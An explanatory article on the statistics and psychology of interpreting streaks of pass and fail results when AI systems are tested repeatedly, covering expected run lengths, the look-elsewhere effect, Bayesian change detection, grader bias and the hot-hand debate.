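# How evaluators interpret streaks of pass and fail results in repeated testing of AI systems

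## What streaks should an evaluator expect when nothing has changed?

Developers and outside evaluators test an AI system by giving it tasks and scoring what it does. A language model's output varies between attempts, so a single attempt is weak evidence of how well it performs. Evaluators therefore repeat the same task, or many tasks of one kind, tens or thousands of times, and record the passes and failures in order in a log. The failures are seldom evenly spaced. Some come in streaks, and evaluators have to decide whether a given streak means anything.

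Here is an invented log of forty attempts, with P for a pass and F for a failure, from a system that has failed about one attempt in ten in the past:

PPPPPPPPPP PPFPPPPPPP PPPPPPPPPP PPPPPPPFFF

Four failures in forty is exactly one in ten, but three of the four came in a row at the end, which is worrying. The evaluator can carry on testing, or she can stop, tell the developers that the system has got worse and hold up a release. Stopping wastes days of work if nothing has changed, but carrying on is a mistake if something broke just before attempt 38. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, describes a common version of this problem, in which users report that an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) feels worse after an update, and a team without systematic tests cannot tell a real regression from noise. Systematic tests help a great deal, but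 their results, like the log above, also contain noise.

### Trials, rates and independence

A trial is one run of an AI system on one test item. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, scores each trial as a pass or a failure. The failure rate is the probability that a trial fails under stated conditions. Evaluators observe only the share of trials that failed, which varies around the failure rate. At a failure rate of 10%, 4 to 16 failures in 100 trials would be ordinary.

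A failure rate applies only under stated conditions, which include how the tasks are chosen. Anthropic notes that each task has its own success rate, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another. If an evaluator runs the easy tasks first and the hard ones afterwards, the chance of failure rises partway through her log, even though the system never changed. If she draws a task at random for every trial, each trial has the same chance of failure, equal to the average over the tasks.

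Trials are independent if, given the failure rate, the outcome of one does not change the probabilities of another. The evaluator can then multiply the probabilities of the individual outcomes. An agent that passes 75% of its trials will pass three particular trials with probability 0.75³, or about 42%, and a system with a 10% failure rate will fail three particular trials with probability 0.1³, or 0.001. After three failures in a row, the second system still has a 10% chance of failing the fourth trial.

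A streak is a series of consecutive trials with the same outcome. "A streak of three" will mean three or more.

### Three explanations for a streak

The simplest explanation for a streak of failures is that the trials are independent, the failure rate is constant, and the failures fell together by chance. If so, the evaluator should do nothing in response to the streak.

The failure rate may also have changed. At some trial, called the change point, it rose to a new level and stayed there, perhaps because the developer shipped a new version. The next hundred trials will then have more failures than the last hundred, and the evaluator should raise the alarm.

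Failures can also cluster more than they would in independent trials with a constant failure rate, even when the system has not changed in any lasting way. For instance, a tool the system depends on might go down for ten minutes and spoil every trial in that window. When failures cluster like this, the evaluator should look for what the failed trials have in common.

Ritzwoller and Romano (2021), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, put the contrast between a constant rate and clustering into exact terms, for basketball shots. Their starting hypothesis is that every shot by a given player has the same probability of going in, independently of the others. They test it against "streaky" alternatives, in which the probability of a hit right after k hits in a row is higher than the player's overall probability of a hit. Translated to failures, the quantity of interest is

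P(failure, given that the last k trials failed) − P(failure).

It is zero under a constant rate and positive under clustering. Ritzwoller and Romano distinguish clustering from a change in the rate by assuming that the process is stationary, meaning that its probabilities do not drift over the record. A real log may not be stationary. If the failure rate jumps halfway through, most failures fall in the second half, so the failure rate right after a failure is higher than the overall failure rate, and the log looks streaky even if no trial affects another.

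### What a constant rate produces

*Long Run Predictions* (Schilling, 1994) shows how to estimate the expected number of streaks using only multiplication. A streak of failures can begin only right after a pass or on the first trial. In 1,000 trials with a 10% failure rate, there are about 900 passes, and about a tenth of them are followed by a failure, which makes about 90 streaks of at least one failure. About a tenth of those, 9, continue to a second failure, and a tenth of those, 0.9, to a third. An evaluator should therefore expect about one streak of at least three failures per 1,000 trials from a system whose failure rate stays at 10%.

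To do this exactly, write n for the number of trials, p for the failure rate and k for the length of the streak. A streak of at least k starts at the first trial with probability p^k. It starts at any of the n − k later places where it would still fit with probability (1 − p)p^k, because the trial before must be a pass. The expected number of streak starts is therefore

p^k × [1 + (n − k)(1 − p)].

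For k = 3 and p = 0.1 this comes to 0.0883 in 100 trials and 0.898 in 1,000.

The expected number of such streaks is higher than the probability that a log has at least one, because some logs contain two or three. The difference is small when streaks are rare and large when they are common. Abraham de Moivre worked out the exact probability in the eighteenth century, and *Type II success runs of Bernoulli trials separated by a gap* (Dilworth and Mane, 2025) restates it as a sum whose first term is the expected number of starts and whose later terms alternately subtract and add back the overlaps. It is 8.5% for 100 trials and 59% for 1,000. If E is the expected number of starts, 1 − e^(−E) approximates this probability well enough for most purposes, and here it also gives 8.5% and 59%.

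The same formula gives the following values for a 10% failure rate.

| Streak of failures | At one named place | Somewhere in 100 trials | Somewhere in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 1% | 60% | more than 99.9% |
| 3 or more | 0.1% | 8.5% | 59% |
| 4 or more | 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.6% |
| 5 or more | 0.001% | 0.09% | 0.9% |

Once streaks are rare, each extra failure makes a streak about ten times rarer. The forty-trial log at the start had about a 3.4% chance of containing a streak of three failures, so an evaluator who reads thirty such logs should expect to see one such streak.

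Streaks of passes follow the same logic with the roles swapped. A streak of passes begins after a failure, so there are about np places for one to begin, and each lasts at least R trials with probability (1 − p)^R. Schilling finds a typical length for the longest streak by asking at what R the expected number drops to one. Setting np(1 − p)^R = 1 and solving gives

R = ln(np) / −ln(1 − p).

If a system fails each trial with probability p = 0.1, its longest run of passes in n = 1,000 trials will typically be about ln(100)/0.105, or 44. An evaluator who saw only that stretch would think the system nearly flawless. The longest streak grows logarithmically with n, so running ten times as many trials adds only about 22 passes to it.

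The longest streak can fall well above or below this figure. Schilling shows that the spread depends on the success rate and hardly at all on the number of trials. In his example of basketball free throws with a 90% success rate, the 95% interval runs from 13 below the predicted value to 35 above it. For the thousand trials, a longest pass streak anywhere from about 31 to about 79 is therefore compatible with an unchanging 10% failure rate. An evaluator can use the longest streak to show that a suspicious-looking log is ordinary, but a log can pass this check and still contain a modest change in the failure rate. Schilling applies the check to ballots from a disputed 1992 election in Los Angeles. One candidate had 51.6% of the 252 ballots in a precinct and at one point received eight in a row, and people wondered about sabotage, but the formula predicts a longest streak of 7.3.

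### Searching a log for streaks

The table has one column for streaks "at one named place" and two for streaks "somewhere", and most mistakes come from confusing the two. On 18 August 1913, a roulette wheel at Monte Carlo came up black 26 times in a row while gamblers bet more and more on red. Schilling puts the probability of 26 spins of one colour, for a specified set of 26 spins, at 1 in 68,411,592. He then treats all the honest roulette spins in history as one sequence, guesses that it contains half a billion spins, and predicts a longest streak of 27. So although nobody should have expected the streak at that table on that evening, its happening at some table on some evening is no evidence of a crooked wheel.

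Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. They meet it when they scan a range of possible masses for the bump that a new particle would leave in their data. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) distinguishes local and global p-values. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no new effect. The local p-value applies to the one spot where the bump appeared, while the global p-value is the probability of a bump at least that striking anywhere in the scan. For a streak of three failures at a 10% failure rate, the local p-value is 0.001. The global p-value is 0.085 if the evaluator looked through 100 trials and 0.59 if she looked through 1,000, so the local p-value overstates the evidence by factors of 85 and nearly 600.

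The probability of a streak at a particular place applies only if the evaluator chose that place before seeing the results. *Statistical Issues in Searches for New Physics* (2014) gives the example of meeting a long-lost colleague by chance on the London Underground. This would be a big coincidence if the traveller had wondered beforehand about meeting that colleague. Otherwise it is less surprising, because meeting any of a large number of acquaintances would have seemed just as remarkable. Similarly, suppose a new version goes live at trial 501 and an evaluator decides in advance to look at trials 501 to 503. If all three fail, she can use the figure of 0.001, but she can't use it if she finds the streak by scrolling through the log afterwards.

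Watching the trials arrive one at a time does not avoid this problem. The evaluator with the forty-trial log noticed three failures as they happened, without looking back through the log. But she would have noticed three failures anywhere in it, so she was still searching. Grosso and colleagues refer to this version of the problem, where an excess can appear at different times as data accumulate, as "look-elsewhen".

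There is no purely statistical answer to how wide "elsewhere" should be. Grosso and colleagues observe that a graduate student may count only the range of her own analysis, while the director of the laboratory has reason to count every analysis done there, so a bump that is noteworthy to the student can be unremarkable to the director. The same applies to AI testing. Suppose a company maintains twenty test suites of 100 trials each, all with a constant failure rate of 10%. The person in charge of one suite has an 8.5% chance of finding a streak of three failures in it, while the person who reads all twenty has an 83% chance of finding at least one. Grosso and colleagues ask analysts to state which "elsewhere" they used whenever they report a global p-value. An evaluator who reports a streak could likewise state how many trials and suites she went through before she found it.

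A finding can remain significant after correcting for the search. Ritzwoller and Romano reanalysed a shooting experiment with 26 basketball players. If none of the players were streaky, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would still flag at least one of them about three times in four, and the original experimenters had dismissed their one significant shooter for this reason. But he had hit 16 shots in a row directly after missing 15 out of 18, and his record stayed significant after standard corrections for testing 26 people. His was the only record in the experiment that gave evidence against a constant rate. Ritzwoller and Romano add that the records were too short to detect streakiness of a plausible size in the other players, so their non-significant results are not evidence that they weren't streaky.

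The simplest remedy is to find the streak in one set of data and judge it with another. Grosso and colleagues list splitting the data among the standard solutions, and it is easier for an AI evaluator than for most scientists because she can usually run more trials. She can use the streak to choose where to look, then use fresh trials, which played no part in that choice, to check whether the failure rate is still 10%.

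### How a streak counts as evidence

A small p-value means that the data would be surprising if the pass rate were constant, but the evaluator wants to know how probable it is, given the data, that the rate has changed. To work that out, she also needs to know how surprising the data would be if the rate had changed, and how plausible a change was before she saw the data.

Return to the three failures at the end of the forty-trial log. At a failure rate of 10% they have probability 0.001. If the rate had jumped to 50% just before them, they would have probability 0.5³, or 0.125. The ratio of the two, 125, is the likelihood ratio: the failures are 125 times likelier under the change than without it. Bayes' rule says how to use it:

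odds after the data = odds before the data × likelihood ratio.

An evaluator who knows how often this system has broken in the past might have put the odds of a jump to 50% just before trial 38 at 1 to 1,000. The three failures multiply those odds by 125, which makes them 1 to 8, so the probability of a change at that point is still only about 11%. Reading the streak's p-value of 0.001 as the probability that nothing has changed would understate that probability, which is about 89%, by a factor of almost 900.

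The 11% covers only a change at exactly that place. The jump could also have come a few trials earlier, followed by some lucky passes, or in the middle of the streak. If every place in the log gets the same prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the probability of a jump to 50% somewhere is about 24%, up from about 4% before the evaluator saw any results. That justifies running more trials, but probably not announcing that the system is broken.

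The probability of a change depends heavily on the prior odds and the size of the suspected change. If the developer had installed a new version right before trial 38, prior odds of 1 to 10 might be fair, and the same three failures would make a change about 93% probable. A jump in the failure rate from 10% to 20% has a likelihood ratio of only 8, since three failures in a row are still rare at 20%. The largest possible ratio is 1,000, for a system that now fails every time, and it would raise prior odds of 1 to 1,000 only to even odds.

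Further trials can help show whether the failure rate has jumped from 10% to 50%. Each new failure multiplies the odds of a jump by 5 (0.5 divided by 0.1), and each new pass multiplies them by 0.56 (0.5 divided by 0.9). Two more failures would raise the evaluator's probability of a jump from 11% to 76%. Nine passes instead would leave her thinking a jump less likely than she did before the original streak. For the same reason, a streak of three failures in the middle of an old log is poor evidence of a lasting change if a long row of passes follows it.

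The calculation so far leaves out clustering, and this omission can distort the result badly. Suppose that short outages, in which every trial fails, begin just before a given trial with prior odds of 5 to 1,000, making them five times as common as lasting changes. Three failures in a row are certain during an outage. If we weigh all three explanations together, the probability of an outage is about 82%, that of a constant rate about 16% and that of a lasting change about 2%. The prior odds here are invented, but with any similar set, evidence against a constant rate is not yet evidence for a lasting change, because clustering may explain the same streak better.

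Courts face the same problem when many patients die in the care of one nurse or doctor. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, discusses such cases. Murder by a healthcare professional is extremely rare, but a long run of bad luck is improbable too, so the court has to weigh the two explanations against each other. Green and colleagues stress a third possibility, that something nobody measured, such as a change in hospital circumstances, was associated with both the nurse's shifts and the deaths. In 1988 prosecutors in Maryland tried Jane Bolding, an intensive-care nurse who had been the primary nurse on duty for 57 cardiac arrests, when no other nurse had more than five in comparable periods. An epidemiologist testified that the probability of this happening by chance was about one in 100 trillion. The judge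 acquitted her. The figure was strong evidence against chance, but it did not show that anyone had injected the patients with anything.

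## How do people judge streaks in general?

An evaluator who sees three failures in a row will usually have a hunch about the fourth trial. She may commit the gambler's fallacy and feel that a pass is due, reasoning that a system that fails one trial in ten is unlikely to fail again so soon. Or she may feel that the system has broken and will keep failing. Basketball fans reason similarly when they want the ball to go to a player who has just scored several times, because they believe he has a "hot hand" and will score again.

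If the trials are independent and an evaluator knows that the failure rate is 10%, a streak of failures gives her no reason to expect either more failures or fewer from then on. Usually she doesn't know the rate that exactly, so the streak is some evidence for a higher one, and it's reasonable to expect slightly more failures than before. It's a mistake to expect many more than the evidence supports. Expecting a reversal makes sense only if something evens the outcomes out, as can happen when an evaluator works through a fixed set of fifty tasks without repeating any. If the five hard ones come early, the rest of her log will have fewer failures.

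### What people expect after a streak

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1971 that people expect a small sample to look like the whole it comes from, a mistake they called belief in the law of small numbers. Someone who believes this expects ten coin tosses to contain about five heads, so after four heads in a row she thinks tails is overdue. Ritzwoller and Romano recount that Tversky and Kahneman found a related mistake among academic researchers, who badly underestimated the sample sizes their experiments needed.

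Gamblers betting their own money sometimes expect a streak to end and sometimes expect it to continue. Lottery players avoid numbers that have won recently, even in games where winners share the pot and an unpopular number would pay more. But they also buy more tickets from shops that have just sold a winning one, and people in experiments pay for useless tips from others who have just guessed right. In *Factors Affecting Perceptions of Random Events*, Bradley (2024) collects these findings and asks what makes people switch between the two expectations.

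People may expect different things from machines and from human performance. Thirty-two undergraduates at City University in London predicted 200 spins of a simulated roulette wheel that was half red and half blue. They won five pence for each correct prediction, lost five for each wrong one, and rated their confidence before every spin. The longer the wheel had kept landing on one colour, the less often they predicted that colour. But their confidence rose with the length of a streak of correct guesses and fell after a streak of wrong ones. The colours and the successes were both independent fifty-fifty events, yet the students expected streaks of colour to end and streaks of right or wrong guesses to continue. The pattern in their confidence was clearest for streaks of up to four. At five it reversed among the students whom the experimenters had falsely told that the wheel followed a system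 they could learn.

The same experimenters gave 33 students in Israel 28 sequences of 21 symbols and asked them to judge where each had come from, for example a basketball player's shots or tosses of a coin. The symbols alternated only 20% of the time in some sequences and 80% in others. The students tended to attribute the streaky sequences to the athlete and the rapidly alternating ones to the coin. They also leaned towards the athlete for sequences that alternated half the time, as a fair coin does on average, and so mistook ordinary chance for a sign of skill.

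Other experimenters kept the streak the same but changed the story of what produced it. Participants were more likely to expect the streak to continue when the process seemed less random. Caruso, Waytz and Epley (2010) similarly reported, in *The intentional mind and the hot hand*, that people who perceive an intention behind a series of events are more likely to expect its streaks to continue. Everyday experience may explain this. Drawing a red card from a deck leaves fewer red ones, so cards do even out, but people doing something skilled warm up, tire and lose concentration, which can produce streaks. It isn't obvious whether an AI system will remind an evaluator of a deck of cards or a skilled person.

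How an experimenter asks the question matters too. Bradley showed 201 online workers 14 tosses of a simulated coin and asked about the fifteenth. The workers knew the coin was fair and the tosses were independent. In half the questions, they bet on heads or tails for slightly unequal payoffs. In the other half, they estimated how often heads would come next and earned more the closer they came to the true frequency.

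The participants expected reversals when they bet but continuation when they estimated frequencies. When they saw the tosses written out as text, each head among the last four made them about five percentage points less likely to bet on heads. When they estimated frequencies, each head among the middle four tosses raised their estimate by about 1.6 percentage points, while the last four had no reliable effect. These effects are small, and about a fifth of the participants answered 50% to every frequency question. *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy* (Dorst, 2024) cites a similar result from a separate experiment by Rao and Hastie (2023), in which people expected reversals more often when they made yes-or-no predictions than when they estimated probabilities.

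An evaluator might give conflicting answers to "will the next trial fail?" and "what is the failure rate now?" Bradley's participants were not testers, and a fair coin's odds are fixed while a system's failure rate can change, so the experiment doesn't show which way a tester would err. But it suggests that a team comparing its members' judgements should ask them all the same question.

### How expecting a reversal leads to belief in a change

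Matthew Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos (2010), in *The Gambler's and Hot-Hand Fallacies*, derive these two seemingly opposite expectations from a single mistake. Someone who believes that outcomes even out thinks long streaks are much rarer than they are. When one happens, she concludes that the underlying rate must be different from what she thought, instead of attributing the streak to chance.

Bradley gives a version of their model for outcomes of two kinds. Translated to failures, it looks like this:

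believed chance of a failure = θ − α × [(x₁ − θ) + δ(x₂ − θ) + δ²(x₃ − θ) + …]

Here θ is the long-run failure rate, and x₁ is 1 if the latest trial failed and 0 if it passed. x₂ is the result of the trial before that, and so on. α sets how strongly the person expects a reversal, and δ sets how quickly older trials stop mattering to her. Bradley uses α = 0.2 and δ = 0.7, based on earlier estimates. If the failure rate is 50%, someone with these values thinks the chance of a failure drops to 40% after one failure, 33% after two and 28% after three.

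Now suppose the system has always failed a certain hard task half the time, and a new version arrives. The evaluator puts the odds at 1 to 10 that the new version's failure rate is 80% rather than still 50%. The new version then fails all of its first trials. The table compares an evaluator who reasons correctly with one who believes in reversals but otherwise follows Bayes' rule.

| Failures so far | Chance that the rate is 80%, correct | Chance that the rate is 80%, believer in reversals | Chance that the next trial fails, correct | Chance that the next trial fails, believer in reversals |
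|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 9% | 53% | 53% |
| 1 | 14% | 14% | 54% | 45% |
| 2 | 20% | 23% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 29% | 40% | 59% | 45% |
| 4 | 40% | 63% | 62% | 53% |
| 5 | 51% | 83% | 65% | 61% |

After one or two failures, the believer in reversals thinks a pass is more likely than not. But she also thinks four failures in a row have only a 1.9% chance of happening at the old rate, when the true figure is 6.25%. By the fourth failure she is 63% sure that the new version is worse, when she should be only 40% sure given the evidence. She still expects reversals just as strongly, but her growing belief in a higher failure rate now outweighs that expectation.

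This fits a pattern Dorst finds in several experiments, in which people increasingly expect a streak to end as it grows, then increasingly expect it to continue once it is long enough. It fits Bradley's results less well. In the model, anyone certain that the coin is fair can only expect reversals, but Bradley's participants expected continuation when they estimated frequencies. They may not have fully believed what they had read about the coin. Even then, under the model, recent heads should have lowered their estimates, and Bradley found no sign of this.

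The mistake can become worse if the evaluator decides when to stop testing. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (He, 2018) models managers who interview candidates one at a time and stop when they find a good one. A manager who believes in reversals expects a good candidate after a poor one, so she learns too little if the second is good and becomes too pessimistic about the applicants if the second is also poor. Her successors inherit her pessimism, settle for weaker candidates, and become more pessimistic still. Similarly, an evaluator who believes in reversals and repeats a test only when the system fails it will tend to think the system worse than it is, because she gives too little weight to a pass on the second attempt and too much to a second failure.

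In a further version of the model, the managers also come to believe that different vacancies attract applicants of different quality, when all the applicants come from the same pool. This helps them explain streaks of poor candidates that they think chance could not produce. Similarly, an evaluator might wrongly conclude that failures cluster by session or machine. These are mathematical results about imagined managers, so they show what misjudging chance would lead to, but not how many people do it.

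Rabin and Vayanos take the belief in reversals as given. Dorst argues that it need not be a mistake and could come from sound reasoning with limited data. He considers a reasoner who doesn't know whether a process is steady, like a coin; "switchy", so that each outcome becomes less likely as it repeats; or "sticky", so that each outcome becomes more likely as it repeats. If she thinks the process is more likely to be switchy than sticky, she should expect a streak to end.

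In Dorst's simulations, typical data from a steady process look more like data from a switchy process than from a sticky one. This is because a switchy process tends to have short streaks, which bring its probabilities back towards 50%, whereas a sticky process has long streaks, which keep its probabilities away from 50%. Most of the simulated reasoners therefore rule out the sticky process sooner, and expect reversals until they rule out the switchy one too. With unlimited data and a perfect memory, they would all discover that the process is steady, but if they remember only recent outcomes, they may never do so.

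One objection is that people expect reversals even from coins and roulette wheels, which they have every reason to think steady. Dorst replies that few people should be certain of this, since roulette wheels have had subtle biases and a tossed and caught coin lands about 51% of the time on the side that was facing up. But a 1% bias is far too small to justify the reversals that people expect, and it favors repetition if the tosser doesn't turn the coin over between tosses. Dorst's argument is more convincing for processes that people don't understand, such as AI systems, so an evaluator who expects a reversal isn't necessarily being irrational. Unlike Dorst's forgetful reasoners, though, she has the whole log and can check whether failures tend to be followed by passes.

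### The dispute over the hot hand

For thirty years, the standard example of people seeing patterns in chance was the hot hand in basketball. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky (1985), in *The hot hand in basketball*, found that nearly all players and fans believed in it, then looked for it in players' actual shots. Their best-controlled data came from 26 players on Cornell University's men's and women's teams. Most took 100 shots each, from a distance at which the experimenters expected them to score about half the time, and changed position after every shot. On average, the players hit 49% of shots taken right after three or more hits in a row, and 45% of shots taken right after three or more misses in a row. The difference was well within what chance would produce. Gilovich and colleagues concluded that a player's shots were much like coin tosses, and that belief in the hot hand was a "powerful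 and widely shared cognitive illusion".

In *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy*, Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) found a bias in this comparison that nearly everyone had missed. It appears even in three tosses of a fair coin. For each of the eight equally likely sequences, we can list the tosses that come right after a head and calculate what share of them are heads.

| Sequence | Tosses right after a head | Share that are heads |
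|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | undefined |
| TTH | none | undefined |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The share exists for six of the sequences, and its average is

(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 5/12,

or about 42%. Anyone who expected 50% from a fair coin would think that heads tend to be followed by tails.

The coin is fair. Of the eight tosses in the table that come right after a head, four are heads. The bias comes from averaging the shares sequence by sequence. HHH contains two heads that follow a head and THT contains only one tail that does, but each sequence counts once in the average. Heads that follow heads are concentrated in a few sequences, so they get too little weight. *Hot Hands, Streaks and Coin-flips* (Gusfield, 2018) criticises two *New York Times* articles for missing this point and telling readers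 that a head is less likely than a tail after a head. For four tosses, the average share is 40.5%, but the probability of a head after a head is still one half.

Miller and Sanjurjo prove that the average share of successes right after a streak of successes is below the true success rate, for any rate between 0 and 1 and almost any length of sequence and streak. If we pick at random one of the tosses in a sequence that come right after a head, it will be tails more often than the coin's true rate of tails. This is because when a toss is itself a head, the next toss also comes right after a head and becomes another candidate, so the first toss is less likely to be picked. The bias is smaller in longer sequences but larger for longer streaks. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, heads make up on average only about 35% of the tosses right after five heads in a row.

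Gilovich and colleagues had calculated such shares for each player and then averaged them over players, so this bias affected their comparison twice. It made the share of hits too low after three hits and too high after three misses. A player with a constant 50% chance of scoring, who took 100 shots, would on average appear to do 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. The players in the experiment had done 3 points better. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected each player's figures, using the player's own success rate, the average difference rose to 13 points, with a standard error of 4.7. For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the NBA in the 2015–16 season was 12 points above the median one. After the correction, 19 of the 25 players who could be compared did better after hits than after misses, and the difference was statistically significant for five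 of them.

They confirmed the result with a permutation test, which rearranges a player's hits and misses in every possible order. If the player's chance of scoring never changes, all these orders are equally likely, so the analyst can see how often a rearranged record would look as streaky as the real one. The real and rearranged records have the same bias, so it cancels out. Correcting for the bias changed the results of other experiments in the same direction. In a repetition of the Cornell experiment with Olympic players, who took only 40 shots each, the difference went from −2 percentage points to about +18.

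Ritzwoller and Romano accept that the bias exists but draw a more cautious conclusion from the same data. As the previous section described, only one of the 26 players was convincingly streaky, and the other records were too short to judge. They also object that people have treated three separate questions as one: whether basketball players are streaky at all, how streaky they are, and whether fans overestimate it. The correction affects estimates of how streaky the players are, but it doesn't measure how streaky fans believe they are. Ritzwoller and Romano find that no existing estimate of those beliefs can be compared directly with the streakiness in the shots. They quote the economist Daniel Benjamin, who writes that Miller and Sanjurjo's work reopens but does not answer the question of whether people believe in "a stronger hot hand than there really is".

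Miller and Sanjurjo have some evidence that players can recognise a hot hand. In their reanalysis of bets that the Cornell players had placed on each other's shots, players scored about 7 percentage points more often when the bettor had predicted a hit. In another experiment, semi-professional players ranked their teammates by how much they thought each improved after three hits in a row, and the rankings agreed well with results the players hadn't seen. Still, Miller and Sanjurjo think it possible, "perhaps even likely", that professionals sometimes see a hot hand that isn't there.

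The original study therefore no longer shows that the hot hand is an illusion. Fans may still exaggerate it, but the basketball data can't show this either. The experiments with coins and simulated roulette wheels are unaffected, since their designers knew that the outcomes were independent.

The same bias can mislead an evaluator who checks whether failures cluster by looking at the trials right after a failure. Miller and Sanjurjo show that if a log of n trials contains m failures in random order, the expected share of failures among these trials is

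(m − 1) / (n − 1).

When four of forty trials fail in random order, the share of failures among trials right after a failure averages 3/39, or 7.7%, rather than the 10% we might expect. An evaluator who averaged this share over many such logs and got 10% would conclude that the trials were independent, when failures had followed failures about 30% more often than they would by chance. In the forty-trial log from the previous section, two of the three trials right after a failure also failed, far above either figure. But three trials are very few, and the evaluator only made the comparison after noticing the streak.

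### How well people notice a change

Most of these experiments ask people what will come next, but an evaluator mainly wants to know whether the failure rate has changed. *Detecting Regime Shifts*, by Cade Massey and George Wu (2005), examines this more directly. Participants watched coloured balls appear one at a time from a source that might at some point switch from mostly one colour to mostly another. After each ball, they estimated the probability that the switch had happened. Massey and Wu varied how different the two mixtures were and how often switches occurred, and compared the estimates with the correct probabilities from Bayes' rule.

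People overreacted when the signals were noisy and changes were rare, and underreacted when the signals were precise and changes were common. Massey and Wu argue that people focus on the signals they have just seen and pay too little attention to the system that produced them. People adjust for how informative a signal is and how often changes happen, but not enough.

Suppose a stable system fails 10% of its trials, and an evaluator fears the rate has risen to 20%. If the prior odds of that rise are 1 to 1,000, its probability after three failures in a row is only about 0.8%. Now suppose another system has just had a major update, and the prior odds are 1 to 10 that the update broke it, raising its failure rate from 10% to 90%. After only two failures in a row, the probability that it is broken is 89%. An evaluator who goes mainly by the failures in front of her might feel about 30% sure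 in both cases, which would make her far too worried about the stable system and not worried enough about the updated one.

If evaluators behave like Massey and Wu's participants, they will raise too many false alarms about small changes in stable systems and be slow to notice when an update has done serious damage. In Rabin and Vayanos's account, people infer too much from long streaks, but they may infer too little when changes are common and easy to see. I know of no reason why testers would be different, but Massey and Wu's participants weren't testing AI systems, and a real failure gives an evaluator more information than the colour of a ball because the evaluator can read what the system did.

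### Streaks in the grader's own decisions

When people grade the trials themselves instead of just watching them, their expectations can affect the results. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires, who all make decisions in sequence. In all three groups, successive decisions alternated too much. For instance, a judge who had just granted asylum was more likely to refuse the next applicant than the merits of the case would explain.

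The gambler's fallacy would produce this pattern. A judge who thinks that several strong cases in a row are unlikely will expect the next one to be weak, and that expectation may decide a close call. A contrast effect, in which an average case looks weak after a strong one, could also produce it. Either way, the decision depends partly on the previous case, which should have no bearing on it. Bradley cites similar evidence about research and development managers. In the experiments and field data that Dorst reviews, people who know a process well come closer to treating its outcomes as independent, so experience seems to help.

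Chen and colleagues studied professionals whose decisions had real consequences, so their study is the closest evidence here to the work of a human grader. The risk that a grader's expectations about streaks will affect a verdict is greatest when the criterion leaves room for judgement, such as whether an answer is "harmful" or an explanation "adequate". These expectations don't affect a program that compares an answer with a fixed solution.

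A grader who is reluctant to score two failures in a row could make streaks of failures rarer in a log while barely changing the overall failure rate. Suppose a system fails 10% of its trials independently, and the grader reads them in order. Right after scoring a failure, he scores one in five real failures as passes. The logged failure rate will be about 9.8%, so nobody checking the total would notice the error. But the expected number of logged streaks of three or more failures in 1,000 trials falls from about 0.90 to 0.58.

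He would also hide real problems. If the system breaks and fails five trials in a row, he has only a 41% chance of scoring all five as failures. Otherwise at least one false pass interrupts the streak, and an evaluator reading the log may think the system recovered. False failures could also interrupt long streaks of passes, if a grader who has passed thirty trials in a row starts to look harder for something to fail.

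An evaluator can guard against this by giving graders the trials in shuffled order and restoring the original order afterwards. A grader may still alternate too much between pass and fail, but trials graded consecutively will no longer be neighbours in the log, so the habit will add scattered errors without systematically breaking up streaks. The evaluator can also have a second person grade some of the trials in a different order. If the two graders disagree mostly on trials that one of them graded right after a failure, the order has probably influenced the scores.

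## Do people read an AI system's streaks differently?

People tend to expect a streak to end when it comes from a roulette wheel and to continue when it comes from a skilled person. An AI system is a machine, but it also does things that take skill when people do them, so people might read its streaks either way. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) tested this by showing three groups the same successes and failures and varying only the stated source: an AI model's predictions, a human forecaster's predictions, or rolls of dice.

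Herold and colleagues registered their hypotheses and statistical tests in advance, so they couldn't choose tests to suit the results. They recruited 900 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and analysed 810 after excluding the fastest 5% and the slowest 5%. Each participant saw 24 sequences of eight outcomes in random order. After each sequence, participants decided whether to count on the ninth outcome being a success, and they earned a bonus if one randomly chosen decision was right.

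Herold and colleagues used real outcomes. They gave ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot five days of rises and falls in an unnamed stock and asked whether it would rise or fall on the sixth, a question they had also put to people in an earlier study. Each correct prediction was a success. For the dice, they simulated rolls and counted every number above a threshold as a success. Participants knew that the threshold stayed the same throughout a sequence, but not what it was.

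### The number of successes and their order

A sequence that ends in a streak of successes usually has many successes in total, so someone who expects another one could be reacting to the streak or to the total. Herold and colleagues chose their sequences to separate these two reactions. Here are four of them, with S for a success and F for a failure:

| | More successes early | More successes late |
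|---|---|---|
| Six successes | SSSSFSFS | SFSFSSSS |
| Two successes | FSFSFFFF | FFFFSFSF |

The two sequences in each row show the same results in reverse order, so they have the same number of successes. Sequences diagonally opposite each other have their successes and failures swapped.

Herold and colleagues measured how participants reacted to the number of successes by comparing twelve sequences containing five or six successes to their inverses, which had two or three. A participant who expected another success after all the mostly successful sequences and none of the others would score 1, and one who ignored the number of successes would score 0. They measured how participants reacted to order by comparing eight sequences whose successes came late to their mirror images. A positive score means that late successes made a participant more likely to expect another, and a negative score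 means that the participant expected a reversal.

| Source | Average reaction to mostly successes | Average reaction to late successes |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.296 | −0.136 |
| AI model | 0.560 | near zero |
| Human forecaster | 0.608 | near zero |

People clearly reacted more to the AI model's record than to the dice's, but it's less clear that they reacted more to a human's record than to the AI model's. The gap between the human and the AI model was 0.048, or about half a sequence out of twelve. Herold and colleagues first used a rank test, which orders participants by the strength of their reaction and checks whether one group tends to rank higher, and found no significant difference between AI and humans. They then fitted a regression to all 19,440 decisions and did find a significant difference. Based on the regression, they conclude that people place AI somewhere between a human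 and a mechanical device.

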